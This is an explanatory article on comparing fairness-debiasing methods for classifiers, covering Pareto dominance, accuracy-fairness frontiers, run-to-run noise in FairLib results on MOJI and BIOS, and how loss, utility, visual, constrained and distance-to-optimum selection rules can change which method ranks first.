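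The choice of scores matters too, because overall accuracy can hide a loss to one group. Suppose group A makes up 90% of the population and group B the other 10%. Model X is right about 80% of group A and 90% of group B, and model Y is right about 82% of each. If fairness means a small difference in accuracy between the groups, Y dominates X, with higher overall accuracy (82% against 81%) and a smaller gap (zero against 10 points), even though it is 8 points less accurate for group B.

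Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, use a stricter definition, under which a dominating model must do at least as well on each group's error and on the gap between them. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extend it to cases where accuracy and fairness use different measures. By this definition X and Y are incomparable. It leaves more pairs unranked, since an extra criterion can remove a ranking but can't create one. It still allows some levelling down. Liang and colleagues show that when the inputs favour one group strongly enough, the frontier includes outcomes that are worse for both groups but have a smaller gap.

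### Eight methods on two datasets

In *FairLib*, Han and colleagues compared an ordinary model with eight debiasing methods on MOJI and two-group BIOS. They reported one trade-off setting per method, with the mean and standard deviation over five random seeds. INLP has no standard deviation because they ran it only once. The accuracy and fairness figures are the same in the 2022 preprint and the later conference version.

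| Method | What it does | MOJI accuracy (%) | MOJI fairness (%) | BIOS accuracy (%) | BIOS fairness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | No debiasing | 72.30 ± 0.46 | 61.19 ± 0.44 | 82.25 ± 0.24 | 85.11 ± 0.81 |
| BTEO | Balances groups within classes in the training data | 75.39 ± 0.14 | 87.75 ± 0.38 | 83.83 ± 0.25 | 90.54 ± 0.91 |
| ADV | Adversarial training | 75.64 ± 0.73 | 89.33 ± 0.56 | 81.66 ± 0.22 | 90.74 ± 0.77 |
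| DADV | Several adversaries that use different features | 75.55 ± 0.41 | 90.40 ± 0.12 | 81.85 ± 0.19 | 90.64 ± 0.48 |
| ADADV | DADV, with the true class as an extra input to the adversaries | 75.02 ± 0.69 | 90.87 ± 0.17 | 81.91 ± 0.34 | 88.96 ± 0.59 |
| FairBatch | Resamples training batches to even out the groups' losses | 75.06 ± 0.60 | 90.55 ± 0.50 | 82.24 ± 0.13 | 89.50 ± 1.25 |
| FairSCL | Pulls vectors of the same class together and pushes vectors of the same group apart | 75.73 ± 0.34 | 87.82 ± 0.43 | 82.06 ± 0.16 | 84.27 ± 0.83 |
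| EOCLA | Adjusts the loss to even out the groups' losses within each class | 75.28 ± 0.50 | 89.23 ± 0.79 | 81.78 ± 0.27 | 88.87 ± 0.94 |
| INLP | Removes directions that predict the group | 73.34 | 85.60 | 82.30 | 88.62 |

On MOJI, five methods are on the frontier. From most to least accurate, they are FairSCL, ADV, DADV, FairBatch and ADADV. Their fairness scores rise in the same order, so all ten pairs among them are incomparable. ADV and DADV each dominate both BTEO and EOCLA, and all seven other methods dominate INLP. Dominance ranks 12 of the 28 pairs of methods.

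Incomparable models are not tied. If one model ties with a second and the second ties with a third, all three tie. BTEO is incomparable with EOCLA, and EOCLA with FairSCL, so treating incomparable models as tied would make BTEO as good as FairSCL, which beats it on both scores.

On MOJI, all eight methods beat the ordinary model on both accuracy and fairness. Even INLP, the weakest of them, gains 1.0 point of accuracy and 24.4 points of fairness. These gains are unsurprising given MOJI's balanced test set. Choosing ADADV over FairSCL gives up some accuracy for fairness, but either method is still more accurate and fairer than the ordinary model.

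On BIOS, the frontier consists of BTEO, DADV and ADV. BTEO dominates the ordinary model and the other five methods. The ordinary model dominates FairSCL, so at this setting FairSCL's debiasing made both scores worse. The frontier also depends on which methods the researchers included. Without BTEO, FairBatch and INLP would join DADV and ADV on the frontier.

### Adding a preference

One way to express a preference is to multiply each score by a positive weight and add the results. As Emmerich and Deutz explain, this ranks every pair and agrees with dominance whenever one model dominates the other. Suppose one point of accuracy is worth $k$ points of fairness. A model's total is then $k \times a + f$. On MOJI, the winner depends on $k$ as follows.

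| Value of one accuracy point, in fairness points | Best method on MOJI |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.9 | ADADV |
| About 0.9 to 11.9 | DADV |
| About 11.9 to 16.8 | ADV |
| Above about 16.8 | FairSCL |

FairBatch doesn't win for any $k$, although no method dominates it. It is just below the straight line between DADV and ADADV, so one of those two always has a higher total. But someone who wants the most accurate model with at least 90.5% fairness would pick FairBatch. Liang and colleagues therefore define their frontier by a broad class of preferences, from minimising total error to minimising only the difference between groups.

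Some decisions don't need a full ranking. Liu and colleagues point to US employment law, under which a selection practice with a disparate impact is unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. A model that dominates the employer's current one is strong evidence of such an alternative, however the court weighs accuracy against fairness. A few incomparable pairs become comparable after *unprocessing*, which undoes a model's fairness adjustment. Ranking the rest requires a preference between accuracy and fairness.

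### Differences too small to trust

Dominance does not depend on how large a difference is. On BIOS, FairBatch is 4.4 points fairer than the ordinary model but 0.01 points less accurate, so the two are formally incomparable. INLP is 0.05 points more accurate than the ordinary model, so it dominates that model. These accuracy margins are too small to justify treating the two methods differently, especially since the INLP figure comes from a single run.

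The standard deviations show how much a method's results vary from run to run. The mean of five runs varies less than a single run by a factor of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$, so a difference slightly below the standard deviation may still be real. Many differences in the table are far smaller. On MOJI, FairSCL is 0.09 points more accurate than ADV, but the standard error of that difference (its typical chance variation) is about 0.36. ADV is 1.5 points fairer, with a standard error of about 0.32. The evidence supports saying that ADV is fairer and that their accuracy is about the same, although they count as incomparable in the table because each has the better mean on one measure.

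Among the five undominated methods on MOJI, the largest difference in accuracy is 0.71 points, between FairSCL and ADADV. That is about two standard errors, which is weak evidence of a real difference when the pair is the most extreme of ten. Fairness varies more, from 87.8% to 90.9%, and FairSCL is clearly the lowest. But DADV, FairBatch and ADADV are within half a point of one another in fairness.

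The BIOS frontier is similar. DADV and ADV are on it because they are 0.10 and 0.20 points fairer than BTEO, but the standard deviations for fairness are between 0.48 and 0.91. BTEO is about two points more accurate than either, which is roughly eight times BTEO's standard deviation for accuracy. For most purposes BTEO is the best of these models on BIOS, even though it doesn't formally dominate the other two.

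Noise can also make one model appear to dominate another. ADV dominates EOCLA on MOJI by only 0.10 points of fairness, and FairSCL dominates BTEO by only 0.07. On BIOS, the ordinary model's lead over FairSCL is about one standard deviation on each score.

Tanji and colleagues found a pattern like MOJI's when they compared five strategies on 102 datasets about employment and travel time. Mean accuracy differed little relative to the standard deviations, while fairness varied considerably. But the standard deviations are across datasets, so they partly reflect that some datasets are harder than others. One strategy could be slightly more accurate than another on every dataset, and the difference could still look small relative to the standard deviations.

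Liu and colleagues develop statistical tests for whether an existing algorithm is on the accuracy-fairness frontier achievable with the same inputs. The tests also handle data with missing outcomes, as when a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, provided the available features explain why the outcomes are missing.

### From points to curves

Each row of the *FairLib* table describes one trade-off setting. A method's frontier consists of its models from all settings, minus the dominated ones. Plotted as a curve, the frontier shows the highest fairness the method reached at each level of accuracy.

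When one method's curve beats another's everywhere, as the group-specific thresholds of Wilms and Heitz beat PF-SMG on Adult, the choice between the two doesn't depend on how someone weighs accuracy against fairness.

The accuracy-fairness curves of two debiasing methods often cross. The *FairLib* preprint by Han and colleagues gives approximate figures for INLP and FairSCL on BIOS. Among models with at least 70% accuracy, the fairest INLP model reached about 95% fairness and the fairest FairSCL model about 89%. Among models with at least 96% fairness, the most accurate FairSCL model reached about 53% accuracy and the most accurate INLP model about 49%. INLP is therefore better for someone who needs at least 70% accuracy, and FairSCL is better for someone who needs at least 96% fairness and can accept accuracy near 50%.

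*Fair Enough*, by Han and colleagues, reports a closer result on four-group BIOS between DADV and A-ADV, a version of adversarial training in which the adversary also receives the true class. A-ADV has the better curve over most of the range, but the curves cross, so Han and colleagues conclude only that A-ADV is better within particular ranges. They mark one model on each curve as an example, and the A-ADV model is more accurate while the DADV model is fairer.

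Their numerical results also show that the method with the higher mean accuracy and fairness depends on how the models are selected. Among the most accurate models, DADV averaged 81.4% accuracy and 59.3% fairness, against 81.3% and 58.6% for A-ADV. Among models chosen to be at least 10 points fairer than the ordinary one, A-ADV averaged 70.0% accuracy and 75.0% fairness, against 69.7% and 73.2% for DADV. However, all four differences are smaller than the standard deviations, so these figures don't establish where the curves cross, or even that they would cross again if the experiment were repeated.

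### Comparing methods

Whether or not dominance ranks two models, the result may not hold for other pairs produced by the same two methods, because each model is one point and each method is a set of points. On BIOS, for example, four methods dominate EOCLA in the *FairLib* table. But after looking at the whole curves, Han and colleagues suggested that EOCLA could be the best choice on that dataset because it was much fairer than the others at comparable accuracy.

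Li, Chen and Yao (2020), in *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?*, give a definition of "better" for sets. Applied to debiasing, method A is better than method B if two conditions hold:

- for every model from B, A has a model that is at least as good on both scores;
- A has at least one model that no model from B matches or beats on both scores.

When two curves cross, each method has models that the other can't match, so neither method is better in this sense. Li and colleagues note that many sets can't be compared under this definition.

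Averaging the scores of each method's models doesn't solve the problem. Suppose method A produces a single model with 75% accuracy and 85% fairness. Method B produces two, one with 82% accuracy and 90% fairness and the other with 60% and 70%. A has the higher average on both scores (75% against 71%, and 85% against 80%), but anyone free to choose a model would take B's better one. Li and colleagues warn that a set of models can have better statistics even though no decision-maker would prefer it.

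Methods whose curves cross can't be ranked from the curves alone. Researchers can pick one model per method with a selection rule, compare the methods only within a range of accuracy or fairness, or reduce each curve to a number. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) plots a curve for each of five methods and reduces it to its hypervolume, the area of the graph that the curve dominates. Three of the methods train a single model and adjust its trade-off afterwards, so one trained model can produce a whole curve.

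Another approach is to count how often each method's models are on the joint frontier across many tasks. In *FairRF* (2026), reweighting had the highest count when fairness was measured by demographic parity. A post-processing method had the highest count under average odds, which combines differences in true and false positive rates. There was no clear winner under equal opportunity.

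## What do the loss, utility, visual and constrained rules pick?

When two methods' curves cross, researchers who want one row per method in a results table have to pick one model from each curve. Han and colleagues' *Fair Enough* lists five selection rules from earlier work. Some researchers took the model with the lowest loss, some took the one with the best performance, and some picked a point on a plotted curve by eye. Others set a minimum for accuracy or fairness and took the model that scored best on the other. The fifth rule combines accuracy and fairness into one number, the distance to an ideal point (DTO), and picks the model with the smallest distance.

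Readers often can't tell which selection rule a comparison used. Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) checked 17 debiasing papers for *MEDFAIR*, a benchmark for fairness in medical imaging, and found no explicit rule in five of them. Another of the 17 reports the best test result on each measure separately, so its accuracy and fairness figures can come from different models.

Suppose methods X and Y each produce three models, with these invented validation scores.

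| Model | Accuracy | Fairness | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 82% | 60% | 0.50 |
| X2 | 78% | 74% | 0.58 |
| X3 | 66% | 90% | 0.80 |
| Y1 | 81% | 64% | 0.49 |
| Y2 | 75% | 80% | 0.62 |
| Y3 | 60% | 95% | 0.90 |

The models, from most to least accurate, are X1, Y1, X2, Y2, X3 and Y3. Fairness rises in the same order, so no model beats another on both measures. Reporting X's best score on each measure would give 82% accuracy and 90% fairness, but no single X model achieves both.

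### Lowest loss and highest performance

The minimum-loss rule picks the model $f$ with the smallest average loss on the $n$ validation examples. For classifiers the loss is usually cross-entropy,

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_f(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p_f(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the true class of example $i$. Han and colleagues trace this rule to two papers from 2018, one by Hashimoto and colleagues and the ADV paper by Li, Baldwin and Cohn.

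The maximum-utility rule picks the model with the highest accuracy or F-score. In *FairLib*, Han and colleagues attribute the rule to Lahoti and colleagues and to Roh and colleagues, who developed FairBatch. The F-score of a class is the harmonic mean of its true positive rate and its precision, which is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right. Averaging F-scores over classes gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. Rappers make up 0.3% of the four-group BIOS training data, so a classifier that never predicts "rapper" loses only about 0.3 points of accuracy, but it can lose up to 3.6 points of average F-score because rappers are one of 28 classes. The average F-score still doesn't compare men with women within a class.

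Loss and accuracy can disagree because accuracy ignores how confident a model is. Suppose one model gives the true class a probability of 60% in each of ten yes-or-no cases. It is 100% accurate and has a loss of 0.51. Another model gives the true class a probability of 95% in nine cases and 5% in the tenth. It is 90% accurate, but its loss is lower, at 0.35.

In the invented example, both rules pick X1 and Y1. X wins on accuracy, 82% to 81%, while Y wins on loss because its loss is lower, 0.49 to 0.50. The winner changes even though the selected models don't, because each rule ranks them by a different score. A table of accuracy and fairness would show X1 as more accurate and Y1 as fairer.

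Neither the loss rule nor the utility rule takes fairness into account. Both are standard for ordinary classifiers, which have only one objective. If debiasing reduces accuracy, these rules tend to pick the model with the least debiasing. Most methods have a setting that leaves the ordinary model almost unchanged, and that setting usually has the best accuracy and the lowest loss. In *Fair Enough*, the most accurate models from four methods on BIOS had accuracies of 81.3% to 81.5% and fairness of 58.6% to 62.4%, compared with about 82% and 58% for the ordinary model. Comparing methods this way shows very little about what they can do, because the selected models have barely been debiased.

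A maximum-accuracy rule can still pick a strongly debiased model when debiasing improves accuracy. This can happen on MOJI if the validation tweets are balanced like the test tweets. If they were skewed like the training data, a model could raise its validation accuracy by using dialect to guess the mood, and the rule would favour biased models again.

Zong and colleagues point out that overall scores also favour the larger group, because a small gain there can outweigh a large loss in a smaller group. They tested how much this matters for ordinary models on their ten medical datasets, measuring performance by AUC (another name for AUROC). Under one rule, they kept only the models that no other model could beat on one group's AUC without doing worse on another's, then picked the one with the highest AUC for the worst-off group. Compared with picking by overall AUC, this significantly improved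 the worst-off group's AUC and did not significantly reduce overall AUC.

Minimum loss is also difficult to use with adversarial training, where the classifier minimises the class loss minus $\lambda$ times the adversary's loss. With two equally large groups, an adversary that can only guess has a loss of about 0.69. A model with a class loss of 0.50 and $\lambda = 0$ has a total loss of 0.50. A much worse classifier, with a class loss of 0.90 and $\lambda = 10$, has a total of about −6.0. Choosing the lowest total would therefore favour a large $\lambda$, no matter how bad the classifier is. Researchers who use this rule need to compare the class loss alone.

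### Choosing a point by eye

Some researchers plot the accuracy and fairness of all their models and pick the point that looks best. According to Han and colleagues, Elazar and Goldberg did this, and so did Ravfogel and colleagues, who developed INLP. The procedure assumes that people can recognise a good compromise by looking at the plot.

A natural choice is the bend in the curve, after which each point of fairness gained means losing more accuracy. Moving from X1 to X2 lowers accuracy by 4 points and raises fairness by 14. Moving from X2 to X3 lowers accuracy by another 12 points and raises fairness by 16, so the bend is at X2. For Y, the bend is at Y2.

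Where a curve seems to bend depends on the scale of its axes. Suppose a reader picks the point on each curve that lies furthest along the diagonal towards the corner where both scores are high. On a square plot with accuracy from 60% to 85% and fairness from 50% to 100%, one point of accuracy takes up twice as much space as one point of fairness, and the reader picks X2 and Y2. If the accuracy axis instead runs from 0% to 100%, one point of accuracy takes up half as much space as one point of fairness, and the reader picks X3 and Y3.

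When a choice has no written criterion, other researchers can't repeat it or apply it to new runs. People who know which curve belongs to their own method may also favour it unintentionally. The plots can be hard to read, too. In *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022) tried 108 combinations of settings on MOJI and 162 on BIOS, each with five random seeds. Several of the methods' curves nearly coincided, so they compared the methods at a minimum accuracy instead.

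Choosing by eye may have made INLP look worse than it is. When Han and colleagues re-ran published methods for *FairLib*, INLP improved more than any other, and its distance to the ideal point on MOJI fell by 15.9 percentage points. They attribute this to both better tuning and model selection, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from no longer choosing by eye.

A plot is still useful for spotting things that one row in a table hides, such as a sudden drop in accuracy. Three of the 17 papers that Zong and colleagues reviewed report the trade-off without picking a single model.

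### Setting a floor on one score

Constrained selection sets a minimum, or floor, for one score and maximises the other. Han and colleagues give a general formula in the *FairLib* paper:

$$f^* = \arg\max_f \; q(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Perf}(f) > h_{\text{Perf}}, \quad \text{Fair}(f) > h_{\text{Fair}}.$$

$h_{\text{Perf}}$ and $h_{\text{Fair}}$ are the floors, and $q$ is the score to maximise. If $q = \text{Fair}$ and only performance has a floor, the rule picks the fairest model that is accurate enough. If $q = \text{Perf}$ and only fairness has a floor, it picks the most accurate model that is fair enough. Han and colleagues cite their own earlier work on DADV and a 2021 paper by Subramanian and colleagues as examples of the rule in use.

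If accuracy must be at least 77%, two of X's models qualify, and the fairer one, X2, has 74% fairness. Y's only qualifying model, Y1, has 64%, so X wins by 10 points. If fairness must instead be at least 80%, X's only qualifying model, X3, has 66% accuracy, while Y2 qualifies with 75%, so Y wins by 9 points.

Reversing the result doesn't require switching from one kind of floor to the other. Moving the accuracy floor is enough.

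| Minimum accuracy | X's fairest model | Y's fairest model | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | X3 (90%) | Y3 (95%) | Y |
| 65% | X3 (90%) | Y2 (80%) | X |
| 70% | X2 (74%) | Y2 (80%) | Y |
| 77% | X2 (74%) | Y1 (64%) | X |
| 80% | X1 (60%) | Y1 (64%) | Y |

The winner alternates because each method has only three models, and a small change in the floor can exclude one of them. It can also matter whether a score equal to the floor qualifies. The *FairLib* formula requires scores *above* the floor, so a floor of 80% fairness excludes Y2, which scores exactly 80%. That leaves Y3 with 60% accuracy, and X wins with 66%. More settings per method make the steps between models smaller, but real methods can still have large gaps. In *Fair Enough*, a fairness floor 5 points above the ordinary model's fairness reduced the accuracy of the selected INLP model from 81.4% to 53.8%.

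The rule makes sense only if there is a reason for the accuracy floor. If a hospital can't use a test with less than 77% accuracy, it can't use Y2 even though Y2 is fairer, so X is the right choice from this list. But if researchers choose 77% because it is 5 points below some baseline, the result depends on an arbitrary cutoff.

### FairSCL and INLP on BIOS

The same reversal occurs in real data. In the *FairLib* preprint, Han and colleagues plot curves for FairSCL and INLP on two-group BIOS, and the curves cross. If accuracy must be at least 70%, INLP is better, with about 95% fairness to FairSCL's 89%. If fairness must be at least 96%, FairSCL is better, with about 53% accuracy to INLP's 49%.

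These readings also imply that either kind of floor can produce either winner. If the accuracy floor drops from 70% to 50%, FairSCL wins because it has a model with 53% accuracy and at least 96% fairness, while INLP's models with that much fairness reach only about 49% accuracy. If the fairness floor drops from 96% to 92%, INLP wins. It has a model that is about 95% fair and at least 70% accurate. FairSCL's models above 70% accuracy reach only about 89% fairness, so any FairSCL model that meets the floor must be less accurate than INLP's.

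The 70% accuracy floor is more realistic than the 96% fairness floor. The accuracy floor allows a loss of at most about 12 points from the ordinary model's accuracy, and INLP, which wins under it, is about 10 points fairer than that model. The classifiers chosen under the fairness floor are about 30 points less accurate than the ordinary model and are wrong about half the time. Few people would use such classifiers, so INLP's win is more relevant to most applications.

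### Floors relative to the ordinary model

Researchers often define a floor by its distance from the ordinary model. In *Fair Enough*, allowing a 10-point loss of accuracy puts the accuracy floor at 72%, and requiring a 5-point gain in fairness puts the fairness floor at 63%. This makes floors easy to set on any dataset, but the comparison then depends on how well someone tuned the ordinary model.

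Suppose the rule for X and Y is "the fairest model within 5 points of the ordinary model's accuracy".

- If the ordinary model has 82% accuracy, the floor is 77% and X wins, 74% to 64%.
- If better tuning raises it to 84%, the floor is 79% and Y wins, 64% to 60%.
- If poor tuning lowers it to 80%, the floor is 75% and Y wins, 80% to 74%.

None of the six debiased models changes in any of these cases.

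Such differences are realistic. Tan and colleagues found that, for an ordinary model, SGD worked better on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, while Adam worked better on Fitz17k, a set of skin images. Using one optimizer for every dataset could therefore make the floor too low on some of them.

Another problem with a relative fairness floor is that the ordinary model's fairness varies between runs. In the adversarial learning study by Han and colleagues, it was 55.5% on four-group BIOS, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points over five runs. If researchers measured the baseline from a single run, chance could easily move a "5-point improvement" floor by more than 2.5 points.

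The ordinary model can also influence how the other methods train. In the same study, Han and colleagues chose the learning rate, batch size and other training settings to maximise the ordinary model's accuracy, then used them for every debiasing method and varied only the trade-off settings. This keeps the comparison simple and saves computing time, but a method that works best with a different learning rate has to meet the floor with settings chosen for another model.

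Tan and colleagues tune each method separately. They first pick a strong ordinary model by its distance from an ideal point. Its accuracy on each group is the minimum a debiased model must reach to pass their no-harm test. Among the debiased models that pass, they choose the one with the smallest accuracy gap. Suppose the ordinary model is correct for 90% of group A and 80% of group B. A model with 91% and 84% passes. A model with 86% and 85% has a smaller gap but falls below the minimum for group A, so they would consider it only if no model met both minimums.

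If no model does, the rule again picks the one with the smallest gap, this time among models that help the disadvantaged group but harm the other. If every candidate makes both groups worse off, it picks the one closest to the ordinary model. Picking the smallest gap here could select a model that guesses at random and is equally inaccurate for both groups.

### When a model misses the floor

A model that meets a floor on the validation set may miss it on the test set. In Tan and colleagues' benchmark, DFR, which retrains a network's last layer, produced models that met both groups' floors on validation data for all seven datasets, but on test data for only two. Across all 13 methods, the selected model fell into the same category on both sets in only just over half of cases. The exception was RandAugment, a form of data augmentation, whose models met the floors on both sets for every dataset.

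Constrained selection is prone to this because the best of many validation scores is partly due to luck, and a small chance variation can drop a model from just above the accuracy floor to below it.

In the adversarial learning study, Han and colleagues used validation data to pick each method's fairest MOJI model, first allowing a 5-point loss of accuracy and then lowering the floor to allow a 10-point loss. The table gives the test results. "A-" again marks a version that also gives the adversary the true class.

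| Method | Accuracy, 5-point loss allowed (%) | Fairness (%) | Accuracy, 10-point loss allowed (%) | Fairness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV | 68.1 ± 10.1 | 92.9 ± 4.1 | 62.5 ± 11.6 | 93.2 ± 6.3 |
| DADV | 71.9 ± 0.5 | 94.7 ± 1.4 | 64.1 ± 12.9 | 95.9 ± 3.7 |
| A-ADV | 70.3 ± 0.5 | 95.2 ± 1.2 | 67.4 ± 1.2 | 96.7 ± 0.6 |
| A-DADV | 72.4 ± 1.0 | 95.9 ± 1.6 | 64.2 ± 9.2 | 95.7 ± 2.4 |
| FairBatch | 74.2 ± 0.6 | 90.5 ± 1.4 | 74.2 ± 0.6 | 90.5 ± 1.4 |
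| INLP | 70.9 | 85.4 | 61.9 | 91.3 |

A-DADV is the fairest method with the 5-point allowance and A-ADV with the 10-point allowance, although both leads are small compared with the variation between runs. On validation data, a larger allowance can't make the fairest acceptable model less fair, because every model that qualified before still qualifies. But on test data, A-DADV lost another 8 points of accuracy with the larger allowance and became very slightly less fair. Han and colleagues attribute this to a choice that did not generalise from the validation set. FairBatch has the same result with both allowances, because none of the extra settings allowed at 10 points was fairer.

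The large standard deviations suggest another problem. ADV's results with the 10-point allowance are almost exactly what five runs would give if three reached about 71% accuracy and 89% fairness, and the other two gave every tweet the same label. On MOJI's balanced test set, a classifier that does that has 50% accuracy and 100% fairness. Han and colleagues don't report the individual runs, so this is only an inference, but it fits all four of ADV's figures for the two allowances. (With the 5-point allowance, the figures fit a single failed run.)

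If so, ADV was selected partly because of its failed runs. They raised its average fairness, while the successful runs kept its average accuracy above the floor. Applying the floor to each run separately would have excluded the failed runs.

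## How do distance and area scores rank models and methods?

A floor rules out a model that misses it by a tenth of a point, however good the model's other score is. The fifth selection rule has no cutoff and picks the model with the smallest distance to the optimal point (DTO). Area scores extend this idea from a single model to a method's whole curve. Both DTO and area scores can rank methods whose curves cross, but the ranking depends on choices that are easy to overlook.

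### From the compromise solution to DTO

DTO comes from engineering, where a designer may want a structure to be both light and stiff. Many designs are usually on the frontier, and dominance can't rank them. Marler and Arora (2004), in *Survey of multi-objective optimization methods for engineering*, describe a remedy that M. Y. Salukvadze proposed in 1971, the *compromise solution*. The designer first finds the best value of each quantity on its own, ignoring the others. Together these values form the ideal point, also called the utopia point. Usually no design reaches it, so the designer takes the design that comes closest. For $k$ quantities $F_1$ to $F_k$ with best values $F_1^\circ$ to $F_k^\circ$, closeness usually means the straight-line distance

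$$N = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} (F_i - F_i^\circ)^2}.$$

In *Balancing out Bias*, Han and colleagues applied this to debiasing, with accuracy and fairness as the two quantities. For a model with accuracy $a$ and fairness $f$, and an ideal point $(a^*, f^*)$,

$$\text{DTO} = \sqrt{(a^* - a)^2 + (f^* - f)^2}.$$

Han and colleagues' *FairLib* software sets both ideal values to 100%. Model X2 from the invented example has 78% accuracy and 74% fairness, so it falls short by 22 and 26 points. Its DTO is therefore $\sqrt{22^2 + 26^2} \approx 34.1$.

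| Model | Accuracy shortfall | Fairness shortfall | DTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 18 | 40 | 43.9 |
| X2 | 22 | 26 | 34.1 |
| X3 | 34 | 10 | 35.4 |
| Y1 | 19 | 36 | 40.7 |
| Y2 | 25 | 20 | 32.0 |
| Y3 | 40 | 5 | 40.3 |

The rule picks X2 and Y2, and Y wins with a distance of 32.0, against 34.1 for X. Squaring penalises a large shortfall on either score, so here DTO favours the models in the middle of each curve.

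Researchers use DTO both to pick a model from each method and to compare the selected models. *FairLib* uses it by default to choose when to stop training and which trade-off setting to report. In their adversarial learning study, Han and colleagues used DTO to decide when to stop training and to compare the models selected under their accuracy floors. On MOJI, with a 5-point loss of accuracy allowed, FairBatch had the smallest DTO, 27.5, against 27.9 for A-DADV, the fairest method. Allowing a 10-point loss increased the DTO of every debiasing method except FairBatch, because the models selected under the lower floor lost more accuracy than they gained in fairness. A-DADV's DTO rose to 36.0.

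*Fair Enough* averages accuracy and fairness over the runs and then computes one distance from the averages, which can make an unstable method look better than it is. Suppose a method's two runs score like X1 and Y3. Their distances from the ideal point are 43.9 and 40.3, but their average scores, 71% accuracy and 77.5% fairness, are only 36.7 away, closer than either run. The distance of the averages can never exceed the average of the distances, so any error favours the method.

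### Dominance and distance

A model that dominates another always has the smaller DTO, provided the ideal point is at least as good as both models on both scores. Suppose model 1 dominates model 2. Then

$$0 \le a^* - a_1 \le a^* - a_2 \quad \text{and} \quad 0 \le f^* - f_1 \le f^* - f_2,$$

and at least one of the right-hand inequalities is strict. Squaring keeps non-negative numbers in the same order, so model 1 has the smaller sum of squares and therefore the smaller distance. It follows that the model with the smallest DTO is always on the frontier, because any model that dominated it would be closer still.

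A model with a smaller DTO than another is not dominated by it, but does not necessarily dominate it. For example, Y2 has a smaller DTO than X2, but X2 is 3 points more accurate, so neither dominates the other.

The condition on the ideal point is easy to violate. *Fair Enough* suggests using the ordinary model's accuracy as the ideal, but on MOJI all eight methods in the *FairLib* results exceed that accuracy, which is 72.30%. If the ideal point combines it with the best observed fairness, 90.87%, EOCLA is 3.4 points away and ADV is 3.7. ADV is better on both scores, but it is farther away because the formula counts its accuracy above 72.30% as distance from the ideal.

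### Scales, weights and exponents

DTO treats the two scores symmetrically. A model that falls short by 20 points on accuracy and 30 on fairness ties with one that falls short by 30 and 20. This doesn't mean that a point of accuracy is always worth a point of fairness. For small changes, one point of accuracy offsets

$$\frac{a^* - a}{f^* - f}$$

points of fairness, so the score with the larger shortfall counts more. At X1 a point of accuracy is worth $18/40 = 0.45$ points of fairness, and at Y3 it is worth $40/5 = 8$.

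This may be a reasonable preference, but not everyone will share it. Han and colleagues acknowledge that DTO assumes users favour neither score, and they suggest adding weights. Marler and Arora give a general form, which for two scores is

$$\Big( [w_a (a^* - a)]^p + [w_f (f^* - f)]^p \Big)^{1/p}.$$

DTO is the case where both weights are 1 and $p = 2$. The next table varies only the fairness weight, keeping $w_a = 1$ and $p = 2$.

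| Weight on the fairness shortfall | Closest model | Winning method |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.35 | X1 | X |
| 0.35 to 0.45 | Y1 | Y |
| 0.45 to 0.71 | X2 | X |
| 0.71 to 1.33 | Y2 | Y |
| 1.33 to 2.43 | X3 | X |
| Above about 2.43 | Y3 | Y |

Every model ranks first at some weight, and the top-ranked method alternates as the weight changes. Plain DTO selects Y because its weight of 1 falls in the fourth row.

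Researchers can change the weight without noticing, for instance by averaging the TPR gaps over groups instead of summing them. If the fairness scores for X and Y came from sums over four groups, averaging would divide each fairness shortfall by four, which is the same as using a weight of 0.25. X1 would then be the closest model, at 20.6, followed by Y1, at 21.0, so X would win.

Marler and Arora warn that distance measures closeness poorly when the quantities have different units, and they recommend rescaling first. Accuracy and fairness are both percentages, but accuracy is the share of correct answers and fairness is calculated from an aggregated gap, so a one-point change in each need not matter equally.

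The choice of exponent $p$ also affects the ranking. With $p = 1$, the score is the sum of the shortfalls, and X3 wins with 44 points, against 45 for both Y2 and Y3. As $p$ grows, the larger shortfall counts for more, and in the limit only the larger shortfall counts. Y2 then wins, with a largest shortfall of 25 points against 26 for X2. According to Marler and Arora, users normally fix $p$ and express their preferences only through the weights.

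A large exponent can also select models that a weighted sum never does, such as FairBatch on MOJI. If the ideal point is the best observed scores, the accuracy shortfall is weighted by 0.6, and methods are ranked by their larger weighted shortfall, FairBatch comes first with 0.40, ahead of ADADV with 0.43 and DADV with 0.47. Marler and Arora explain that this "min-max" score can reach every point on a frontier as the weights vary, while a weighted sum misses points where the frontier curves inward.

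### The location of the ideal point

In the original DTO calculation in *Balancing out Bias*, Han and colleagues divide each score by the best value in their results and measure the distance to (1, 1), rather than using 100% as the ideal. For example, DADV had 74.5% accuracy and 81.5% fairness on MOJI, and the best values for any model were 74.9% and 92.9%. The ratios of 0.995 and 0.877 give a DTO of 0.123.

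The location of the ideal point can change the ranking. The table below uses two ideal points for the MOJI results from the *FairLib* preprint. The first is (100, 100), which Han and colleagues used. The second combines the best observed accuracy (75.73%, from FairSCL) with the best observed fairness (90.87%, from ADADV).

| Method | DTO from (100, 100) | Rank | DTO from best observed scores | Rank |
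|---|---|---|---|---|
| DADV | 26.27 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| ADV | 26.59 | 2 | 1.54 | 4 |
| ADADV | 26.60 | 3 | 0.71 | 2 |
| FairBatch | 26.67 | 4 | 0.74 | 3 |

The other four methods keep their ranks. Dividing by the best values, as in *Balancing out Bias*, gives the same order as the second version.

ADV is 0.62 points more accurate than ADADV but 1.54 points less fair. When the ideal is (100, 100), both methods fall short by nearly 25 points in accuracy and about 10 in fairness, so gaining a point of accuracy reduces the distance about as much as gaining 2.5 points of fairness. ADV's higher accuracy then barely outweighs its lower fairness, and it leads by 0.002. When the ideal is the best observed scores, both methods fall short by less than one point in accuracy, and ADV ranks behind ADADV because it is less fair.

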